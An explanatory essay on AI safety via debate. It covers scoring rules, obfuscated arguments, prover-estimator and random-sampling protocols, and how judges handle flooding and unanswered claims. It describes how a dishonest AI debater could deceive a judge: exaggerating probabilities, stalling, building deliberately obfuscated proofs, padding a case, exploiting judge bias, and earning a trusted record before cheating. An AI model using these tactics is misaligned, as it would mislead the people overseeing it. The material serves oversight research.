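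A dishonest debater could also stall. If the debater who chooses the next topic is picked at random, a dishonest one can return to the same question on each of its turns, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano therefore had both sides say, at the end of each round, whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither would, the debate ended, and if both would, one of them was picked at random to choose.

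Suppose a win earns 1 point and each choice deducts 0.05. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach the opponent's mistake loses 0.2 points and ends up with 0.8. A dishonest debater can make ten choices, lose 0.5 points and still find no mistake, because the honest argument contains none. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, since a method that usually ends in a draw would be useless.

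Stated probabilities caused a different problem. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

A proper scoring rule, under which debaters get their best average score by stating their real probabilities, removes this advantage. Barnes and Christiano used one based on how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the exaggerator gains about 0.03 when a claim is true and loses about 7.6 when one is false, because the honest debater gave that outcome 200 times the probability the exaggerator did. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator gains 2.8 and loses 15.3. The debaters must then train to maximise their average score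 rather than their number of wins.

Separate probabilities can still mislead when the answers depend on one another. Suppose the dishonest debater's case requires two claims to be true, and the honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. If the honest debater gives each claim a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true, when the real chance is zero. The battery judge who multiplied overlapping ratios made the same kind of error. Under the revised rules, debaters state each probability on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can then give the first claim 50% and the second 0%, because the second must be false if the first is true.

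### Flaws that neither debater can find

All these repairs assume that an honest debater can locate the opponent's mistake. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong but in which neither can find the error. Barnes ran into one in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. If no energy was lost, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say which step failed.

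A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, which is shorter and more compelling. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, because the judge would again have to compare the overall strength of two large arguments, in subjects they might not understand at all.

Barnes and Christiano show with formal logic how someone could build such an argument deliberately. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks an unrelated statement, P, that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

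- P is true.
- If P is true, then F is true.

Together these two steps would prove F, which is false. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if P is true, the second step is false. If P is false, the first step is false and the second counts as true. Either way, exactly one step is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether P is true can only guess which.

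Suppose the opponent challenges the first step. The debater picks another 50% statement, Q, and defends P with two more steps:

- If Q is true, then P is true.
- If the previous step is correct, then P is true.

If P is true, both of these are correct. If P is false, exactly one is wrong, and which one depends on Q. The debater can defend the original second step in the same way, using a third statement. The argument now has four steps at the bottom. Exactly one is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one.

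Every further level doubles the number of steps and halves the chance that any given step is the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 steps, each with a chance of about 0.1% of being wrong. The honest debater still knows that F is false and that one step must be wrong. But to find that step, they must guess correctly ten times in a row, which happens about once in 1,024 attempts, and give up points for each choice. At the rate in the earlier example, they would give up 0.5 points and almost always end at a true step.

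The method also works in ordinary language. A debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had studied. Barnes later told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment, and had mostly constructed such arguments and judged by eye that they seemed hard to refute. The logic example proves that the problem can exist, but it is less certain how often trained debaters would create it.

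The judge cannot simply reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest physics arguments, and each map had around 30 points when it was less than half complete. An error at any one of many points could have undermined the argument. If the judge let an opponent win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, dishonest debaters would say it about correct arguments. Whether or not there is a mistake, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be right.

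Sometimes a debater can show that an opponent should be able to find any mistake in the debater's argument. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors but doesn't know what they are, so cannot say which claim is false. The judge might still learn that checking this proof is much easier than finding the factors, so if the opponent cannot find an error in the proof, there probably isn't one. The physics arguments had no such clear difference in difficulty.

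Flooding and obfuscation prevent the honest side from answering in different ways. In a flood, B may be able to refute each of A's twelve arguments but lack the room to refute them all, so it helps to give B more space or to let one exposed falsehood decide the debate. More space does not help B against an obfuscated argument, because B does not know what to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how recursion loses its intended efficiency when exactly one step is wrong and neither debater knows which, because the opponent then has to check every step.

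An argument's structure matters more than its length. A hidden error in one of A's twelve separate arguments would not change the verdict, but a hidden error in a thousand-step chain would leave the conclusion unsupported. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with two kinds of argument: those small enough for someone to find any flaw, and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws, which a random check would probably reveal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed a protocol in which the opponent wins if neither side can locate the flaw. As a result, the protocol rejects some correct arguments that depend too heavily on individual steps.

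## Checking a random sample of many arguments

Many separate arguments for a conclusion can be easier to check than a chain of reasoning in which every step must hold. If the conclusion can withstand a few errors in its support, the case for it fails only when many of the supporting claims are false, and a judge who checks some at random will probably find a false one. A chain can fail because of a single false step, which a random check will probably miss.

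*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, illustrates this with a dispute about published research. Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified, and the debaters agree to accept this if most papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. A majority is 50, so her conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of the 66 do not qualify. Her opponent, Bob, can check this without knowing beforehand which papers are bad. If her conclusion is wrong and he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding a bad one. If he picks ten, his chance of finding at least one is at least 96%.

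Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify. One bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and a single random check has a 2% chance of finding it. Bob would have to check 48 of the 50 to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

These two claims differ in sensitivity, which is how easily errors in a few supporting claims overturn a conclusion. The total number of claims hardly affects how well random checks work. If there were 9,999 papers and Alice said that 6,666 qualified, ten random checks would still expose a false majority about 94% of the time.

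Passing a random check therefore means little until the judge knows how the claims support the conclusion. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false. A random check of five claims misses both errors 76% of the time. Suppose the conclusion needs all 40 claims, and the judge initially thought the document was equally likely to have two errors or none. After it passes, the judge should be only 57% confident that it has none, and would need to check 31 claims to have a 95% chance of finding an error if there are two. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the claims, the two errors don't undermine it.

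### Prover-estimator debate

Debate researchers began studying sensitivity because of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the error. One way to avoid them is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) had a debater write out the entire argument in steps a person could check. The opponent points to a faulty step, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. But the debater must still write all of that text, which recursion was meant to avoid.

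In computer science, the PCP theorem shows that a prover can encode a proof so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a reasonable chance of noticing that it is wrong. But this encoding requires an exact mathematical description of a correct step. The theorem fails when some steps depend on human judgement, which a checker can consult but cannot write out as a formula. Checking a random sample of human judgements therefore requires arguments that already tolerate some errors.

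In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives probabilities instead of looking for the error:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the topic of the next round.
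4. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim directly.

Each round also tests whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with the probability he gave for the claim they support. Alice gains in proportion to the size of any error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she named the wrong one.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have to guess, but here he can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose one that is true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides an error among ten more sub-claims in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice knows her argument contains a mistake, but she can gain very little from Bob not knowing where it is.

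However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being changed from its correct answer. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the question is whether most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of changing, even if the errors are related. For a chain of 99 links, ρ is 99, so a 1% chance of error in each link could add up to a 99% chance that the chain fails.

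An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) puts the condition less formally. If Bob is 90% sure of each sub-claim, he should be perhaps 95% sure of the conclusion. This can happen when the sub-claims are separate pieces of evidence, but not when they form a chain. The paper proves that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but leaves open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge could recognise that it is independent.

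Barnes replied in the comments that the condition excludes any argument that needs all its steps to be correct. Barnes doubted that the result should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, but thought that honest debaters in the earlier physics experiments might have avoided some trouble by relying more on independent lines of evidence. That is a reason for A in the battery case to present twelve modest arguments even if it could construct one intricate proof.

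Prover-estimator debate also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a round. For twelve sub-claims, that factor is about 69 billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still win with a false answer to a particular one.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether models would learn to play this game as the theory predicts. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate questions about long reading passages. Stronger models judged the final sub-claims. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the untrained model. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims did not follow from one another and the estimator gave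 probabilities close to 50%.

Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives and what training can teach, and not just to scale. Their evidence for this is weak, because even their largest model is tiny by current standards, and none of the models could reliably divide a claim sensibly and estimate how likely each part is to be true, as the game requires. They also used short debates and did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that a correct reward scheme does not teach such models to play well, but it does not show how capable models would behave.

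### Choosing the sub-claims at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate, but it lets Bob choose the next topic at random instead of estimating probabilities. Before they start, the debaters agree on an aggregator (such as a majority vote), a sensitivity limit ρ and a number of levels d. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
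2. She divides it into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. Her labels must produce her answer under the aggregator, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her answer is to errors in the labels. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her label for it.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have gone down d levels.
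6. The judge answers the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her label matches the judge's answer, and Bob wins if it does not.

The measure in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is any set of labels that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. When Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers qualify, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ and solves this problem:

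minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

with every tᵢ ≥ 0, and with the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1

This is a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the limits are simple sums. The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by that total.

The usual definition puts the weights on the blocks instead. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B, and the problem is:

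maximise the sum of all the w_B

with every w_B ≥ 0, and with the weights of the blocks that contain any one sub-claim adding up to at most 1

The two problems always have the same answer. The second describes how thinly Alice could spread her errors. If she chose at random among blocks of false labels that each make the conclusion wrong, the sensitivity determines how low she could keep every label's chance of being false.

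Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and all 66 have a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. If exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers qualify, the sensitivity is 4. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 qualify, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. The same reasoning gives a sensitivity of n for a chain of n links, where the aggregator is AND (the conclusion holds only if every sub-claim does).

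These weights also explain why random checking works. If Alice's answer is wrong, some of her labels must be false, and correcting them would change the conclusion. The false labels therefore form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. All the labels together have a total weight of at most ρ, or she would have lost in step 3. Bob's random choice therefore lands on a false label with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels,

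probability that Alice loses ≥ (1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … = ρ⁻ᵈ

With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels, Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing if her answer is wrong. She cannot reduce this chance by arguing more cleverly, but it is too low for a single debate to be a useful check. If she gave the same wrong answer in 191 separate debates, Bob would have at least a 95% chance of winning at least one, and the judge would answer at most 191 questions. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 questions. An honest Alice wins all 191 debates, as long as she can keep her argument within the sensitivity limit and label every sub-claim correctly.

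Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one applies to each question separately, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together. He doesn't need to recognise a false claim, so an obfuscated argument gives her no special advantage.

No other protocol can do much better on such arguments without using more information. The paper proves that if every step in an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ questions. At a sensitivity of 4, with three levels and 95% accuracy, that is 58 questions. If the checker asks fewer, there is always some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion and that the checker is unlikely to examine. The bound holds even if the checker can see the entire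 tree of sub-claims and has an honest Bob to help. It assumes that the final questions are all different and that the checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for it.

Many real cases combine low and high sensitivity. Alice's majority of 66 papers tolerates 16 errors, but each paper may itself depend on ten steps that all have to be correct, and having many papers does not make any one of them easier to check. In that case, the sensitivity is about 3.9 across the papers and 10 within each paper, so a random path finds the error only about once in 39 debates.

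A judge may be able to check a conclusion without an opponent if it would stay the same even when a small fraction of the human answers behind it were wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they designed protocols for such conclusions that need only one model. The number of human answers the checker needs is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the fraction of wrong answers the conclusion can tolerate. They suggest making a task more tolerant by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But in the battery case, the judge would still need B, because checking A's arguments would never have revealed the outside laboratory's repeat test.

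### Five checks for twelve arguments

The same method works for arguments that have weights instead of votes. Assume for now that A's twelve arguments are independent and that B's repeat test is sound. A needs eight arguments to outweigh the test, so its case fails only if at least five of the twelve are worthless, meaning that their true likelihood ratio is 1. Five random checks would then have at least a 97% chance of finding a worthless one.

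If A had given only eight arguments, one worthless argument would reverse the result. The table shows how the extra arguments make A's case easier to check.

| Arguments A gives | Worthless arguments needed to reverse the result | Sensitivity | Chance that five checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 63% |
| 9 | 2 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 92% |
| 11 | 4 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 97% |

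A judge with ten minutes could spend nearly two minutes on each of five arguments, instead of about 46 seconds on each of thirteen.

When the arguments have different strengths, the judge should check the stronger ones more often. Suppose A has one argument with a ratio of 8 and eight with a ratio of 1.5. Their combined ratio is about 205, which outweighs B's 20. B wins if the strong argument and at least one weak one are worthless, or if at least six weak ones are worthless. Solving the linear program gives the strong argument a weight of 5/6 and each weak one a weight of 1/6. The judge should pick the strong argument first 5 times in 13, and each weak one 1 time in 13. If enough of A's arguments are worthless to change the result, the first check finds a worthless one at least 46% of the time.

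What the judge looks for in each check also matters, because a false argument can be evidence for the other side. If A said that the treated cells ran cooler and the log shows that they ran hotter, the observation may count against the additive. If each false argument has a true ratio of 1.5 in B's favour, only three are needed to reverse the result, and a judge who checks five arguments will find at least one of the three 84% of the time.

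A's arguments could also all be slightly overstated, which can be enough for B to win even though none is worthless. A judge who asks only whether each argument has some value will pass all five. The judge should instead ask whether each argument is as strong as A claims. Checking even one could then expose the problem, but only if the overstatement is large enough to notice. Random checks work best on factual claims that a judge can settle, such as what a log contains.

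The repeat test needs different treatment because all five of its conditions must hold. If one fails, checking a single condition at random finds the failure only one time in five. The judge would do better to ask A which condition it disputes and check that one.

### Padding a true case

Since extra arguments make a case less sensitive, A may be tempted to invent some. Suppose A has eight sound arguments, which are enough to outweigh the repeat test, and adds four false ones. The additive really works, and a judge who weighed everything correctly would side with A. But if A loses whenever a check finds a false claim, checking five of the twelve arguments at random gives A a 93% chance of losing.

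If A gave only the eight sound arguments, it would pass every check. It would still lose under the protocol if the sensitivity limit were below 8, because one error could reverse its conclusion. A would then need more real evidence, since padding would almost certainly fail.

In training, the size of the penalty matters as well as the chance of being caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a scheme in which an AI auditor screens another model's answers. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If a random review finds an error the auditor missed, the scheme can penalise both models, so the auditor does not gain by staying silent. In a debate, random checks would likewise discourage A from padding, even when B overlooks the false claims or has no room to answer them. If the judge checks five of twelve arguments, each false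 one has a 5 in 12 chance of being caught, so A loses on average by adding one if the penalty is more than 1.4 times what A gains from a false argument that the judge misses. If the judge checks only one argument in twenty, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain.

A strict rule also punishes honest mistakes. If each of A's twelve arguments has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake, A has a 77% chance of passing five random checks. That is better than the 54% chance it would have against an opponent who finds every mistake, but A would still lose almost a quarter of the time.

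The judge can reduce this injustice by tolerating a few errors and checking more claims. Suppose three of Alice's 66 papers are honest mistakes, far too few to threaten her majority. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Chance that Alice loses with 3 bad papers | Chance that Alice loses with 17 bad papers |
|---|---|---|
| Check 10, allow no errors | 39% | 96% |
| Check 10, allow one error | 6% | 80% |
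| Check 20, allow two errors | 2% | 95% |

Alice's majority is real if 3 of her papers are bad, but false if 17 are. Doubling the number of checks catches almost as many false majorities as the strict rule and nearly eliminates the unfair losses. But it deters Alice less, because she can now pad her case with a few false papers at little risk.

### What the sample cannot show

Checking individual arguments shows whether they are sound, but not whether they overlap. If nine of A's observations are accurate but come from one unusually good batch, each will pass the check.

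*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post by a 14-year-old student, works out how a shared flaw affects the earlier version of prover-estimator debate. That version combined many pieces of evidence by majority vote to make an argument stable. If each piece has an independent chance of being wrong, adding more soon makes a wrong majority very unlikely. But if all the pieces rely on one assumption that is false 5% of the time, each piece is wrong 5% of the time and so is the majority, however many pieces there are. Measuring how often individual pieces are wrong would not distinguish the two cases, because independent pieces could also each be wrong 5% of the time.

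The post suggests using past debates to estimate how often a debater's errors occur together. If they often do, it suggests trusting that debater's majorities less. This requires a long record, and a patient debater could build up a good record before exploiting it.

A judge who suspects a particular kind of overlap can check random pairs of arguments for it. A's twelve arguments form 66 pairs, and in 36 of them both observations come from the same batch. Checking one random pair therefore has a 55% chance of revealing the shared batch, and checking three different pairs has a 91% chance. But the judge has to know to compare batch numbers. If the cells came from different batches but the same faulty charger distorted every reading, a judge comparing batch numbers would miss the problem. Smaller overlaps are also harder to find. If only two of the twelve arguments shared a source, checking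 one random pair would have a 1 in 66 chance of revealing it.

Random checks also depend on the judge answering correctly. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a positive tone as probable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she could give the false ones a positive tone. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem and can make the result unsafe even if the debate works as intended. Repeating the check would not help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time.

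### Counting what the judge reads

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* counts how often a protocol must ask for human judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* instead introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the debate and the original input together, to be sure of deciding correctly. This measure doesn't count the debate's length or the debaters' work.

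The main result is that this number grows very slowly. Suppose a calculation has about a million steps, each combining two earlier bits into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge needs about 20 bits to read which step Bob means, since 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. The judge then reads Alice's result for that step and the two values it came from, and checks whether they agree. That makes 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds just one more. In general,

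bits read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

The paper proves that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. (These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by allowing some fixed advice for each input length.) If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits, or 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

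Random choice matters so little here because Bob knows where the error is. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a false step. The random protocol is for debaters who cannot, and it requires the judge to ask more questions when the argument is more sensitive. If B can tell which of A's arguments are worthless, it should point to one, and the judge needs only one check. Otherwise, the judge needs about five.

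The measure also leaves out much of what makes judging hard for people. B needs only four bits to say which of A's twelve arguments it disputes, but the judge may need the whole ten minutes to decide whether that argument is any good. Checking a date in a log and deciding whether a study was well designed can each produce a one-bit answer, though the second is usually harder. People also need context to understand a claim, while the judge in the proof can check one step without knowing what the calculation is about. That judge also never misreads a step and always applies the same rule.

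The paper lists several of these gaps as open problems. One is how many queries a judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power, if the judge were a language model whose workings the debaters could not inspect, or if the answer depended on human values. Another is whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts.

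## Handling arguments that the opponent did not answer

A judge who checks five of twelve arguments leaves seven unchecked, and the opponent may not have answered those either. Answering an argument usually takes more words than making it. A can say "the treated cells ran cooler" in five words. B then has to explain that a cell's temperature depends on how hard the charger drives it, that the agent charged the treated cells more gently, and that their temperature is therefore not evidence about the additive.

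Suppose a claim takes 15 words, a refutation takes 60, and debaters A and B each have 240 words. A can make 16 claims and B can answer four, which leaves 12 dropped (unanswered) arguments. If both word limits double, A can make 32 claims and B can answer eight, so three quarters still go unanswered. As long as both debaters have the same word limit, the share of claims B can answer depends only on the ratio of a claim's length to a refutation's.

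B also has no words left for its own case. For every 60 words it spends on the outside laboratory's repeat test, it leaves one more claim unanswered.

Suppose A makes sixteen claims, and B has room either to refute four of them or to make sixteen new claims. If the judge counts every unanswered claim as a point, B shouldn't refute anything. Refuting four claims leaves A ahead by twelve points to none, while making sixteen new ones ties the score and leaves the judge with 32 claims that nobody has examined.

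### The Gish gallop

The best-known name for flooding, the "Gish gallop", comes from American debates about evolution. It refers to Duane Gish, a creationist who often challenged biologists to debates, spoke fast and confidently, and bombarded them with falsehoods and non-sequiturs. Scientific American (2024) credits Eugenie Scott with coining the term in 1994. Scott was the founding executive director of the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution. In *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), Scott doubted that debating creationists did much for science education, because a well-prepared supporter of evolution rarely came out ahead.

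Definitions of a Gish gallop differ on whether the claims have to be false, but in both cases the opponent runs out of time to answer. In a newspaper column that NCSE quotes, Scott described a gallop as a mass of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot refute in the time available. *Gish gallop*, an entry on a website about word origins, reserves the term for lies and uses "squid ink" for a large number of accurate, relevant points.

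### What silence is evidence of

B's silence about a claim is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the chance that B would stay silent if the claim is sound, divided by the chance that B would stay silent if the claim is flawed.

Suppose eight of A's sixteen claims are flawed, and B can refute any flawed claim but never answers a sound one. If B had room for eight answers, it would refute all eight flawed claims, and the judge could be sure that the other eight were sound. With room for only four, B leaves four flawed claims unanswered along with the eight sound ones. A sound claim is then twice as likely as a flawed one to go unanswered (a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5), which raises the chance that an unanswered claim is sound from 50% to 67%. If all sixteen claims were flawed, B would still refute only four, and the twelve unanswered claims would all be flawed.

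In both cases, the judge sees B refute four claims and leave twelve unanswered. Because B chose which claims to answer, the four refutations show only that at least four claims were flawed.

The judge would learn more by drawing four claims at random and asking B to answer those. B could refute all four every time if all sixteen claims are flawed, but only about 4% of the time if half are. Four refutations would therefore be good evidence against the twelve claims that nobody discussed. But the draw may miss the claims that matter most, so it works best when A's claims are about equally important.

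### What competitive debaters do

In US policy debate, two teams argue for and against a proposed government policy. Speakers often read their arguments much faster than normal speech, a practice called spreading. If a team drops an argument, meaning it doesn't answer it, the judge usually treats the argument as conceded, even if the judge personally disagrees with it.

This convention keeps the judge's own opinions out of the decision and gives each team a reason to engage with the other's case. It also rewards speed, because a team effectively wins every claim that its opponents have no time to answer. Some American judges resist this. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of statements by tournament judges, Andy Orr says that a few well-developed arguments can be more persuasive than a larger number of arguments. Orr asks speakers to try to answer arguments individually in their main speeches,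 but lets them answer several as a group.

Another remedy is to make arguments easier to answer. *Adjudicating a CARD Debate* is a judging guide for a newer format in which both sides share outlines of their arguments before the round and take all their evidence from a common library. An opponent who has seen a claim in advance can prepare a short answer to it.

British Parliamentary debating, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), has four teams, two on each side. The manual from WUDC (2023) tells judges that the number of arguments does not matter in itself. They should assess how important each conclusion is to the debate and how well the speaker has supported it, as an intelligent, well-informed voter with no specialist knowledge would. An argument that nobody answers keeps the weight it had when the speaker made it, but it does not count as proven.

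The manual also lets a team ignore a claim that is both seriously implausible and marginal to the opponent's speech, but not one that the opponent's whole case depends on. Spreading gains little under these rules, since judges cannot find an argument persuasive if it is delivered too fast to understand. The voter standard is meant to keep judging fair, because judges come from many countries and know different subjects, and results would otherwise depend on who happened to be judging.

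This text goes back to the 2015 championship. According to WUDC, the organisers overhauled the manual in 2021 and have since updated it for the 2026 event. A 2024 manual from Pusat Prestasi Nasional, an Indonesian government body that runs student competitions, follows the world edition that was current at the time. It says that speakers don't strictly have to answer every argument, and that a bare assertion deserves little credit. But it tells judges to treat a team as conceding a major claim if the team had the chance to challenge that claim and didn't.

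The British Parliamentary and American approaches are therefore more similar than they first seem. Both can treat silence as a concession, but under the Indonesian manual the claim must be major and the other team must have had an opportunity to respond. A flooder's fifteen-word assertions mostly wouldn't be major claims. If they were, the judge would have to decide whether an opponent with room for four answers had a fair opportunity to respond to sixteen claims.

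Both manuals have a separate procedure for teams that could not reply, for instance because they had already spoken. The judge estimates how well the argument would have stood up to an answer. WUDC calls this the argument's robustness and treats estimating it as a last resort. The manuals' examples concern speaking order, late explanations and refused questions, but the same reasoning applies to a speaker who ran out of words.

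But it is harder to apply in an AI debate. An experienced debating judge can often guess a good reply to an argument about taxation. The battery judge doesn't know enough chemistry to guess how B would have answered the ninth argument, which is why there are two debaters. The judge can still see whether A gave any reason for a claim, and count the unsupported steps between the claim and the conclusion.

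### Silence by choice

Courts also treat silence as a concession when a party could have responded and chose not to. The D.C. Circuit describes a rule of the federal trial court in Washington that lets a judge treat a motion as "conceded" if the other side files no opposition in time. In a 2015 case about legal fees, the D.C. Circuit recounts that Texas responded to its opponents' motions with a three-page "Advisory" containing one brief argument, and added that it would take no further part unless the court asked. The trial court held that Texas had conceded virtually every other issue by deliberately choosing not to address it.

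Texas could have answered but decided not to. B had room for only four answers and had to leave the other twelve claims unanswered, so its silence on them is much weaker evidence of what it believes.

English courts apply a similar principle to witnesses. Under the rule in the UK Supreme Court's *TUI v Griffiths*, a party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must challenge the witness about it in cross-examination. The rule, which also covers experts, is meant to be fair to the other party and the witness and to help the judge assess the evidence. According to Falcon Chambers' *Case Note re Tui v Griffiths 2023 UKSC 48*, the opposing lawyer criticised Mr Griffiths's expert only in a written outline and closing speech, when it was too late for Mr Griffiths to arrange for the expert to come and answer.

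An AI debate needs the same protection against late attacks. If B waits until its final turn to attack an argument, when A can no longer reply, the judge cannot know whether A had a good answer. In the opposite case, where a team saves a new argument for its last speech, judges should ignore the argument without further penalty under the Indonesian debating manual.

### Four rules for the unanswered claims

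Suppose B has already presented its repeat test, which has a likelihood ratio of 20, and then uses 240 words to answer four of A's sixteen claims. Each claim sounds as though it has a ratio of 1.5. The judge could treat the twelve unanswered claims in several ways.

Suppose that if A is a flooder, all sixteen claims are worthless and B refutes the four it answers. If A is honest, suppose all sixteen are sound and independent, and B's four answers fail. A careful judge with unlimited time would then reject the flooder's case at odds of 20 to 1 and accept the honest debater's at about 33 to 1 (1.5¹⁶ ÷ 20). The table shows the odds on the battery report under each rule.

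| Treatment of unanswered claims | A is a flooder | A is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them as conceded | 6.5 to 1 for | 33 to 1 for |
| Ignore them | 20 to 1 against | 4 to 1 against |
| Keep a quarter of their strength | 6 to 1 against | 1.2 to 1 against |
| Let one answer cover four related claims | 20 to 1 against | 33 to 1 for |

If the judge treats silence as concession, the flooder wins, because twelve worthless claims, each with an apparent ratio of 1.5, together outweigh the repeat test. The rule also confuses conceding a fact with conceding its weight as evidence. B may accept that the treated cells ran cooler but not that this justifies a ratio of 1.5. A judge who adopts this rule should treat only the stated fact as conceded and decide separately how much it supports the report.

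Ignoring unanswered claims stops the flooder but defeats the honest debater, who gets credit for only four sound arguments out of sixteen. Worse, B can keep A's whole case from counting by answering none of it.

The third rule discounts an unanswered claim according to how long an answer would have taken. The claim keeps a share of its strength equal to the number of words needed to make it divided by the number needed to answer it. In the table, each unanswered claim takes 15 words to make and 60 to answer, so it keeps a quarter of its strength. Strength here means the logarithm of the claim's ratio, so twelve claims at a quarter strength are worth three at full strength. A claim that B could have answered in 15 words would keep all its strength, because B had little excuse for not answering it.

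This stops the flooder, and the honest debater comes close to winning but still loses. The discount is too harsh on good arguments because it reduces even the strength they would have had without an opponent. Only the extra confidence the judge draws from B's silence should depend on the effort of answering. That effort is also hard to estimate, because B will say that every answer would have been long, and a judge who doesn't know the answer cannot easily tell whether that is true.

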